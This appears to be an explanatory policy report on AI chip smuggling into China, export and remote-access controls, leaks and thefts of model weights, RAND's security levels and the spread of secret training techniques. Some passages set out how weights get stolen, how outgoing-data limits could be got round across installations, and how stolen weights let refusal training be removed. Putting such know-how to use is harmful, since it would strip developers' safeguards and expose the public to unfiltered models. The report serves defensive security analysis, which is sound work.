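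Epoch AI puts the combined median at roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. That was about as much compute as the American developer xAI had at the time. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's total at the low end of the interval and well over half at the high end.

The low end of Epoch AI's combined estimate, 290,000, is probably too high. Epoch AI combined the two models by averaging their random draws, with more weight on the diversion model. Averaging narrows the range because a low draw from one model is often averaged with a higher draw from the other, so the combined low end is above that of either model. This would be reasonable if the models' errors were independent, but both rely on press investigations, including some of the same cases. If reporters have exaggerated the trade, both estimates are too high.

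### What the detection rate does to the total

The largest uncertainty in the diversion model is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the top of the range as 60%. It based this partly on detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Drug smuggling is a worse comparison, because investigators can uncover years of past chip sales through company records, even if they recover none of the chips.

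Dividing 282,000 by 25% gives 1.13 million, more than twice the diversion model's median of 530,000. The median is lower because Epoch AI discounted the allegations. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, as did between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then reduced the total by about another 20% to account for inaccurate reporting.

Using the middle of each range approximates the calculation. Three-quarters of the Supermicro figure is 106,000, half of the Megaspeed figure is 55,500, and the other cases add about 30,000, for a total of roughly 191,000. The 20% reduction leaves 153,000, and dividing by 25% gives about 610,000. That is close to Epoch AI's 530,000, and the difference presumably comes from the exact shape of the ranges Epoch AI used.

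The table applies other detection rates to both starting figures.

| Share of smuggling that comes to light | Total if every allegation is true | Total after the discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |

The discounted totals at 80% and 10% nearly match the two ends of the diversion model's interval, so the detection rate alone could account for most of the interval's width. More indictments will not necessarily narrow the range, because a new case may mean either that smugglers were moving more chips than previously thought or that investigators are catching a larger share of the same trade.

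### Other estimates

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In its median case, these chips made up 10% of the compute for training and 6% of the compute for running models that China acquired that year. As a check, its researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warned that the data was patchy and probably unreliable.

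Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compared the results with its own.

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

The estimates differ more in H100-equivalents than in number of chips because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers were moving newer chips. For 2025 it assumed a roughly even split between Blackwell chips and older ones, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. The Supermicro indictment and a *Financial Times* investigation both support the assumption that a large share were Blackwell chips.

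The estimates' broad agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale model uses the CNAS ranges for the number of dealers and their sales. If CNAS misjudged the size of the Chinese market, the CNAS, ChinaTalk and resale-model estimates would probably all be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's diversion model is more independent, and its median is lower than the resale model's.

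*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a report by C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. One buyer, a state-owned telecommunications institute, bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Buyers often included the chips in large orders for many kinds of equipment, which makes individual purchases harder to find.

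The count of 56 chips is compatible with Epoch AI's figure of 280,000 for 2025, because C4ADS counted only chips it could identify in the contracts it examined, and the biggest buyers are probably private companies that have no reason to publish their contracts. The records also don't show when the chips entered China, and some A100s may have arrived before October 2022. The records are mainly useful as evidence that institutions with links to the state can get restricted chips in small numbers. Small numbers may be enough for some military or surveillance uses, because running a modest model takes far fewer chips than training a leading one.

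### Why leaked chips differ from leaked files

Unlike a copied file, each smuggled chip adds only its own computing power, and the buyer has to pay for every one. Breaking up a smuggling network therefore reduces the number of chips that reach China afterward, though the earlier ones stay there. Arresting someone who leaked a file doesn't stop it from spreading once others have copied it.

The formula for how long a compute barrier lasts can convert the extra compute into time. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Another 660,000 would multiply that stock by 1.6. With a yearly efficiency gain of 2.5 times, the time saved is:

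> ln(1.6) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 0.5 years

Smuggling would thus have let Chinese developers reach a given level of capability about six months sooner. Epoch AI's low estimate implies three months and its high estimate almost a year. If efficiency improves fivefold a year, the six-month figure falls to between three and four months. These are national averages, so a developer that obtained an unusually large share of the smuggled chips would have gained more.

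By these figures, China had only about 8% of the world's AI compute, even including smuggled chips. Smuggling has clearly weakened the controls, but Chinese companies still have a far smaller supply of chips than American ones.

Price also limits the trade. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One smuggler reportedly resold servers for $103 million that normally cost about $50 million. A company with a fixed chip budget would get a third fewer chips at 1.5 times the normal price, and half as many at twice the price. If efficiency improves 2.5 times per year, the company would be five to nine months behind one that paid the normal price. Chips are only part of the cost of a data centre, so the real effect would be somewhat smaller. The premium may also disappear at times. CNAS cites a September 2024 *Financial Times* report that Nvidia's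 chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

Buyers of smuggled servers can't easily ask the manufacturer for repairs or engineering help. Many chips are also scattered among small buyers. Dealers told *The New York Times* in 2024 about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one described an order of 2,000. Chips in different companies' server rooms can be used to answer users' questions or run small experiments, but they can't easily be combined for one large training run. Large diversions, such as the one alleged in the Supermicro case, are more worrying because they could supply a whole data centre.

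Smugglers also have to start again with each new generation of chips. By Epoch AI's conversion, about 50 B200s have as much computing power as the 400 A100s in the Janford case. A country that stopped receiving new chips would keep its old ones, but their share of the world's compute would shrink.

Smugglers can quickly get the first units of a new chip. The *Financial Times* found that by mid-2025 the B200 was the most sought-after restricted chip on the Chinese market and was widely available there, only months after Nvidia started shipping it in quantity. The controls therefore only briefly delay a buyer who needs a few of the latest chips, but they cause a much longer delay for a company that needs a hundred thousand in one place.

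### Legal purchases and rented chips

Legal sales have supplied a large part of China's compute. Between the H20's introduction in 2024 and its restriction in April 2025, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100s. Smuggling seems to have grown when the United States cut off that supply. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips entered China between April and July 2025.

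A Chinese company can also use Nvidia chips without importing them. It can rent computing time in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, send its data and code over the Internet, and download the trained weights. Epoch AI's estimate excludes this compute because the chips stay abroad and such rentals were generally legal, subject to rules on who the customer was and what it was doing.

Renting chips avoids most of the drawbacks of smuggling them. The customer gets the newest chips in one place, with the manufacturer's support, and doesn't have to worry about inspections. For the US government, renting chips has an advantage over exporting them, because the data centre's operator can disconnect the customer. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have argued in a CNAS commentary that the United States should rent AI chips to China rather than sell them.

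In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The restriction depends on where the parent company is based, so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by renting through a foreign subsidiary.

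The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or about a thousandth of the compute xAI had at the end of 2025. Data centres networked to work as one are counted together. Chinese companies can apparently still rent smaller amounts at separate sites, which would be useful for running models but much less so for training a large one.

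Data centres that already provide more than this have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they may lose access to further American chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the government also makes "contestable" claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal. Those claims could matter for past deals, such as one The New York Times reported, in which the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia.

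The effect on Chinese developers could be large. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually goes six months between major releases. Moonshot expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. If every interval doubled, its next three models would be six, twelve and eighteen months late, so a brief delay would become a medium one by the second release.

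That projection is uncertain even if the sources have reported Moonshot's view accurately. The rule still allows small rentals of foreign computing power, and the government may grant licences. Moonshot could also buy more Huawei chips or find ways to train with less compute. If its releases are further apart, each could bring a bigger improvement, so its models would fall behind by less than the length of the delay suggests.

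Zhipu AI may provide an earlier test. The same article reports that the company had hoped to finish training and release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but that the new restrictions could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The model was already behind schedule, partly because American developers had made distillation harder, so the chip rule would account for only part of the delay.

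The rental market shows early signs of adjusting. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 some weeks later. This 7% drop is what one would expect if Chinese customers were leaving, though it could have other causes.

Some of those customers may now turn to smugglers, as others seem to have done when the United States restricted the H20. The November rule also makes smuggling harder, because it requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. A smuggler with a front company in Malaysia must now persuade the American government, as well as the seller, that the company is a genuine customer.

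## Leaks of model weights

Someone can steal model weights by copying a file, without the warehouses, false papers and front company that smuggling chips requires. In at least three cases between 2022 and 2024, weights that a developer had meant to restrict ended up on public websites.

### NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu

The American company Anlatan runs NovelAI, a service that generates stories and anime-style pictures. It launched its image generator on 3 October 2022, according to Nieman Lab. Three days later an intruder got into the company's private code repositories and took the weights along with much of its software. Both soon spread through 4chan, an anonymous message board.

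Anlatan sent takedown notices over the following weeks. A discussion on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, reproduces two that Anlatan sent to Google on 12 November about online notebooks that distributed the files (*anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*). On 30 November Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub, which hosts software projects, to remove one repository and 23 copies of it, and complained that it had caught the same user once before. The repository held some of the company's server code and links to the leaked files. Removing it would delete the links but not the files they led to. Sixteen of the 23 copies had "NovelAI" in their names while the original had "ImageAI", presumably because its owner had renamed it to attract less attention.

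Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied. Reddit users claimed that Meta approved applicants without asking much, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak*. About a week after the release began, somebody posted a download link on 4chan. Meta asked some websites to remove their copies, but the files also circulated through BitTorrent, where users download pieces from one another's computers, so no central host could delete them. In July 2023 Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2. The leak therefore gave outsiders a good language model about four and a half months before they could legally get a better one from Meta.

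The French company Mistral built a model from Llama 2, and that model leaked too. Around 28 January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted it on Hugging Face as miqu-1-70b, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The posted copy was quantised, meaning its weights had been rounded to fewer bits so that the model would fit on cheaper hardware. The Decoder reported that in most early tests the leaked model did at least as well as Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had released openly.

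Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked the model. Mistral had finished the main training run on 27 September 2023, the day it released another model, Mistral 7B, so the weights had stayed private for four months. The leaked copy contained a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help a company trace which customer's copy got out but does not stop anyone from running the model. Mensch did not ask Hugging Face to remove the copy, and suggested only that the poster "might consider attribution". By then another user had converted the model back to an uncompressed format, which is more convenient for further training, but this could not restore the detail lost in rounding.

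Of the three companies, only Anlatan lost its weights to a break-in. Meta and Mistral had already shared theirs with outsiders. Meta's leaked a week after it gave them to many researchers, and Mistral's leaked four months after it gave them to a few customers. That fits the idea that a secret is more likely to leak when more people hold it, but three cases are too few to establish a rate. The list also leaves out every model whose weights have stayed private.

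### Unauthorised use and open release

News reports also use the word "leak" when nobody has obtained any weights. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, but did not release it to the public. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that members of a private chat group had been using the model since the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up involved in AI training.

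Anthropic later gave its own account in a risk report, summarised in the security blog rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software use a hosted model. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had reached the weights.

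If the group had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off its access to the model. The group could also have run the model without the developer's safeguards, many of which are separate programs that check requests and answers. Anthropic's later models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, but Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to invited users and offers Fable 5 more widely with broader filters. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, but anyone who has the weights can train them further to stop refusing.

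Openly released weights cannot be recalled any more than leaked ones can, but the owner chooses when to release them and can first test the model for dangerous abilities. On the day Mistral released Mistral 7B to everyone, it finished training another model, which it offered only to selected customers and which later leaked under the name miqu. Some users at first suspected that Mistral had leaked miqu itself, because it had also published Mixtral by posting only a BitTorrent link.

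### Has anyone stolen a leading closed model?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of the weights of a leading closed model. In the breaches that have become public, the intruders took other things. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 (Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*). In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP stole source code and training data from Mistral (OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026)). In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation rather than by stealing weights (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026)).

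This record is weak evidence about what intelligence agencies have done. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts on security and AI, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Unlike a person who posts weights on 4chan to get noticed, a state would want to use them quietly, and the developer might never find out. If states had carried out three thefts, and each independently had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would still be a 73% chance that outsiders had heard of none of them.

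If companies had to report thefts of model weights, an absence of reports would be somewhat better evidence that none had occurred, though companies can report only the thefts they notice. Anthropic's (2026) legislative proposal classes the unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident".

### How long the file takes to move

The sheer size of the weights file helps its defenders. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The time needed to send them is:

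> transfer time = file size in bits ÷ bits sent per second

A thief can halve the time by first rounding each weight to half a byte, at some cost in quality.

| Connection speed | One byte per weight | Half a byte per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |

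At a gigabit per second, which is modest for a data centre, a thief could copy a model's weights overnight. At a megabit per second it would take about three months, giving the security team many chances to notice. A limit on outgoing data can therefore work even after an intruder has got past every other defence. Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind in *Activating ASL3 Protections* (May 2025). Its systems look for unusual outgoing traffic and can block it, and the company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would be very unlikely to finish before somebody noticed.

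To protect against leading intelligence agencies, RAND suggests a much stricter limit. The hardware itself would cap all data leaving the protected machines at, for example, 5% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes per year, or about 13,000 bits per second. Even a thief who used the entire allowance would need 20 years to copy the file, or ten if each weight were rounded to half a byte.

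A limit on outgoing data also restricts the model's answers. At 13,000 bits per second, an installation can send roughly 260 words of plain English each second, enough for perhaps ten users at once. A company with millions of customers would need a huge number of separately protected installations, each with its own copy of the weights. A thief who controlled twenty of them could take a different twentieth of the file from each and have the whole model in a year.

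RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely hamper legitimate use. The arithmetic suggests that each group may be right about different models. A tight cap looks practical for a new model that only a few researchers use, but very disruptive for a popular public service.

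Network limits also cannot stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, or a recipient who already has a copy from sharing it. They would not have prevented the LLaMA or miqu leaks.

### RAND's security levels and what developers claim

RAND identified 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It then estimated which attackers could use each method and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers a system should be able to stop.

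| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption and a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage with hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
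| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off completely from outside networks; eight layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A layer counts as independent only if it should hold after all the others have failed. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and expected developers to need government help to reach it. A commercial service has to stay connected to its customers, and nobody had worked out how to do that at SL5.

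The levels are rough guides, especially at the top. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether developers needed to restrict access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

Developers mostly describe their security by the attackers they aim to stop, and since 2025 the leading ones have claimed protection against criminals and terrorists but not against states. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. A few months later AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were also relying on security to keep their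 weights from extremists who might want biological weapons. The blog's author doubted that the companies' security was good enough to rely on for this.

Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's security levels and recommends protection from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do, with SL4 for models that can carry out AI research almost without humans. But AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* points out that these are only recommendations and that the company gives no details of how it would meet them.

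In mid-2026 Attack Surface AI judged that the leading developers were broadly at SL3. It noted that Anthropic had adopted some SL4 measures, but that its limits on outgoing data were built into the network, whereas SL4 requires them to be built into the hardware. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as rud.is summarises it, excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no leading developer can currently withstand such attackers. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company nonetheless recommends SL4 for the industry.

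Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic's report lists ten controls on its weights but blacks out the caveats to six of them. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said some developers' weights were still on researchers' laptops, which would fall short even of SL2. Developers also rent much of their computing power. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critique on an online forum, argues that a model can be no safer than the cloud company that stores it. That seems right for weights the cloud company's own staff could reach. Encrypting the weights inside the chip while the model runs would help, but RAND thought in 2024 that the technology wasn't ready.

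A state that made stealing a particular model a priority could therefore probably do it, while ordinary criminals would probably struggle. Anthropic expects stealing weights to become relatively more attractive as developers make distillation harder and check their customers more carefully.

### Why a leak can't be undone

Neither Anlatan nor Meta managed to remove its weights from circulation, and Mistral didn't try. A takedown notice works only if the host complies, and anyone who has downloaded the file can upload it somewhere else. Deleting even 99% of the public copies would achieve almost nothing, because the remaining 1% can supply everyone who wants one.

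Copies also become harder to recognise. A user can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, or merge it with another by averaging the two sets of weights. Either changes the weights enough that a search for identical files finds nothing. In the Hugging Face discussion that reproduces Anlatan's notices, users argue about whether the creator of Anything v3.0, a popular model for anime pictures, built it from the stolen NovelAI weights, but the evidence they offer is weak. To have a derived model removed, Anlatan would first have to prove where it came from.

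Weight security therefore has to work before the first public leak. But a state that steals a model privately has good reason not to share it, so the number of users may stay small for years, even though the owner has lost all control over the weights.

### What a stolen model is worth

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still needs chips to run the model. The Decoder noted that the largest versions of LLaMA needed hardware that organisations could afford but most hobbyists could not. Quantisation reduces the memory required by storing each weight in fewer bits. A model the size of miqu, with 70 billion weights, takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight but only 35 gigabytes at half a byte, which fits on two high-end gaming cards.

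A small group could afford to run even a much bigger model. A trillion weights at half a byte each fill 500 gigabytes. Two of Nvidia's B300 chips have 576 gigabytes of memory between them and would cost about $14 per hour at the late-2026 rental price of about $7 per hour each. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief could therefore have generated roughly 12 trillion words for the price of the training.

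A government that wanted to use a stolen model throughout its economy or armed forces would need many thousands of chips, so export controls on chips hinder it far more than they hinder a small team.

A stolen model also becomes outdated. Miqu was four months old when it leaked, and Mistral released a newer flagship, Mistral Large, on 26 February 2024, four weeks after the leak. Open-weight models often match a closed one within months, so even perfect protection of today's weights may delay competitors only briefly.

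This reasoning assumes a single theft. An intruder who keeps access can take each new model as the company finishes it, so the stolen copy never falls far behind. According to RAND, most advanced groups that break into computer networks stay there for years before anyone discovers them.

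## How fast secret training techniques are reproduced

A stolen training technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights go out of date. In their RAND study of this kind of know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on human judgements about which answers are better. Someone who learned that method before it was published in 2017 could have made each of their later models more useful, though they would still have needed compute, data and engineers good enough to apply it.

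Techniques matter because they save a lot of compute. According to figures the RAND study cites, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold reduction per year.

### GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1

Three well-known systems have reproductions with clear dates.

| Original | What its developer kept back | Follower | Raw lag |
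|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI), May 2020 | Code, dataset and weights | OPT-175B (Meta), May 2022 | Two years |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind), November 2020 | Code and full method, until July 2021 | RoseTTAFold (University of Washington), June 2021 | Under seven months |
| o1-preview (OpenAI), September 2024 | Training method and the model's raw reasoning | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Four months |

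OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 described the model's design and many of the settings for its training run. The South Korean company Naver announced a comparable model about a year later. Meta's OPT-175B came two years after the paper, but it was the first comparable model whose weights outside researchers could obtain.

Secrecy about techniques explains little of the two-year lag. Meta's team had a trained model 78 days after starting the project, and the training run took 33 of those days. If OpenAI's code had eliminated all the other work, it would have saved about six weeks. The lag was mainly due to the cost of compute, a shortage of engineers who could manage such a large run, and Meta's late start.

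Secrecy probably hindered smaller groups more. EleutherAI, a collective whose members mostly worked part-time, spent over a year on its code before it released a model in February 2022 that was about a ninth the size of GPT-3. A cloud company gave it the computing time. EleutherAI based its training settings on the ones OpenAI had published because it lacked the resources to search for its own.

AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind outlined the method at a scientific meeting after the program won an international competition, but published the details only the following July. By then, a small academic team at the University of Washington had a program that was nearly as accurate. Epoch AI notes how little public information the team had to work with. Secrecy could therefore have delayed the team by at most seven months, and probably less, since even a full description takes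 time to turn into working software.

OpenAI's o1 was the first widely available reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview. The finished model, R1, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, against 79.2% for the full version of o1. It was slightly behind on graduate-level science questions, with 71.5% against 75.7%. OpenAI later suspected DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, so R1 may not have been a fully independent reproduction.

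The four months between the releases of o1-preview and R1 understate how long OpenAI's secret lasted, because OpenAI discovered the technique before it released o1-preview. Press reports in November 2023 described an OpenAI project called Q*, which many observers regard as a forerunner of o1. If the main idea dates from then, DeepSeek took about fourteen months to match it. Secrecy may explain only part of that lag. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which it finished only in December 2024, so it might not have been able to use the technique much earlier. The delay caused by secrecy was therefore probably brief.

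### What an announcement gives away

A new model is evidence to competitors that a similar project can work, even if its developer explains nothing. Suppose a project costs $20 million and would be worth $100 million if it worked. It is worth starting only if the chance of success is above 20%. A research manager who put the chance at 10% before the model was announced would have turned the project down, but may approve it after seeing a rival succeed.

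Other teams can also learn from an announcement which method to try. If one of five plausible methods works and each takes two months to test, a team testing them one at a time will need three tests on average, or six months, to find it. If the announcement reveals which method works, the team needs only two months. OpenAI revealed something similar about o1 when it said that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that the model kept improving with more training and more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the details of its method, but other laboratories now knew which approach to use their compute on.

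GPT-3 had a similar effect. Its design differed little from GPT-2's, so the main news was how much making a model larger could improve it. Some researchers worried that the paper was more dangerous than the model because it showed everyone that spending millions of dollars on a bigger model would pay off.

Techniques differ in how easily outsiders can detect them, a property Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call observability. Customers can see that a model reasons before it answers, but a subtle improvement to the training run may leave no trace in what the model writes. A developer can hide even an observable technique by using the model only internally, but the model then earns no money from customers.

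### Papers, job changes and conversations

Many techniques have spread because their owners published them. Researchers want credit for their work, and a laboratory that lets them publish recruits more easily. Leading American developers now publish much less about their best methods, but one open competitor can undo their secrecy. Four months after o1-preview came out, DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model, so a laboratory that had made no progress on reasoning models could start from a working method.

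Researchers also take what they know to their next employer. California, where many of the leading developers are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Epoch AI points out that researchers move to the leading companies as well as away from them, and that the richest companies can outbid the others. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn between $100,000 and $200,000. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Job changes may therefore help the leaders at least as much as their followers.

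Conversation is harder to trace. RAND consulted 20 specialists in AI research and security, who consistently ranked human sources as the greatest threat. Employees may accidentally reveal too much at a conference or a party. The specialists also observed that the most valuable ideas are not necessarily the most complicated. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, is simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

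### Theft, lawsuits and exposed code

The best-documented theft of AI know-how took place at Google, where Linwei Ding became a software engineer in 2019. He began copying confidential files in May 2022, while a Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. According to the indictment, he pasted the contents into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he uploaded more than 500 files within a year. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

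In 2023, while still working for Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Prosecutors said its documents contained plans to copy and improve on Google's computing platform. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

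On 1 September 2026 the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay Google's costs of about $189,000. Business Today reports an additional fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller 2026) reports $2,500. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

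The case is good evidence that an employee can take a great deal without much skill. We can learn little from it about how much time theft saves a follower, because nobody has publicly shown that Zhisuan built the platform it planned. Theft by a competent intelligence service would also be less likely to appear in court records.

Companies have had trouble using the courts against one another over trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that employees who left for OpenAI had taken source code and other secrets with them. The judge dismissed that version of the suit in February 2026, and in June dismissed a later version that focused on one engineer, Xuechen Li. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li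 might have done so. The June dismissal was "with prejudice", so xAI cannot file the same claims again, but it doesn't establish that no know-how moved between the companies. A former employer may struggle to prove that a rival has its secrets, because the evidence is usually inside the rival company.

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, in a routine software release. The tool runs on the customer's computer and determines which files the model reads and which commands it runs. RAND's definition of valuable know-how includes such software, because a good tool gets more out of the same model. But the code contained neither the model's weights nor Anthropic's training methods, so it was much more useful for building a rival tool than for training a rival model. As with leaked weights, Anthropic could not recall the copies that people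 had already downloaded.

### RAND's five levels of protection

The RAND study, published in July 2026, describes what it would take to keep such know-how secret. Most of the 44 attack methods it lists also apply to weights. Six are specific to know-how, including drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, recruiting former staff and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The specialists judged that amateurs could use several of the methods, such as using exposed passwords. An AI coding assistant that can search all of a company's code creates another risk, because it may show employees things they don't have permission to see.

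The study's five levels correspond to the same classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights, from amateurs to the most capable states. An organisation can choose different levels for its weights and its techniques.

| Level | Some of the added measures | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software that detects intruders on important computers | Minimal |
| 2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
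| 3 | Formal compartments with lists of who may enter; no personal devices; monitoring for unusual behaviour by staff | Noticeable |
| 4 | Networks cut off from the outside; two people needed to open the most sensitive material; strict rules on foreign travel | Reshapes how the organisation works |
| 5 | No remote work; nobody works in more than one top compartment; living quarters on site | Severe |

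A compartment is a group of people and systems that hold one part of the company's knowledge. At level 2, employees keep compartments separate through an informal habit of not sharing more than necessary. At level 3, software enforces this as a written rule. At level 4, the company encrypts each compartment separately, so even a spy who gets a job inside one learns only that part.

Dividing access to techniques into compartments slows research because a new model depends on many techniques working together. Someone improving the training data may need to know how the model's design has changed. At level 5 that person could not belong to both top compartments, and the company would have to plan its research around the restriction. In the study, security at that level also takes priority over keeping systems running, even in an emergency.

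RAND's specialists largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals. Those with an intelligence background mostly considered these essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Both groups accepted that the strictest measures improved security and cost a lot, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the cost.

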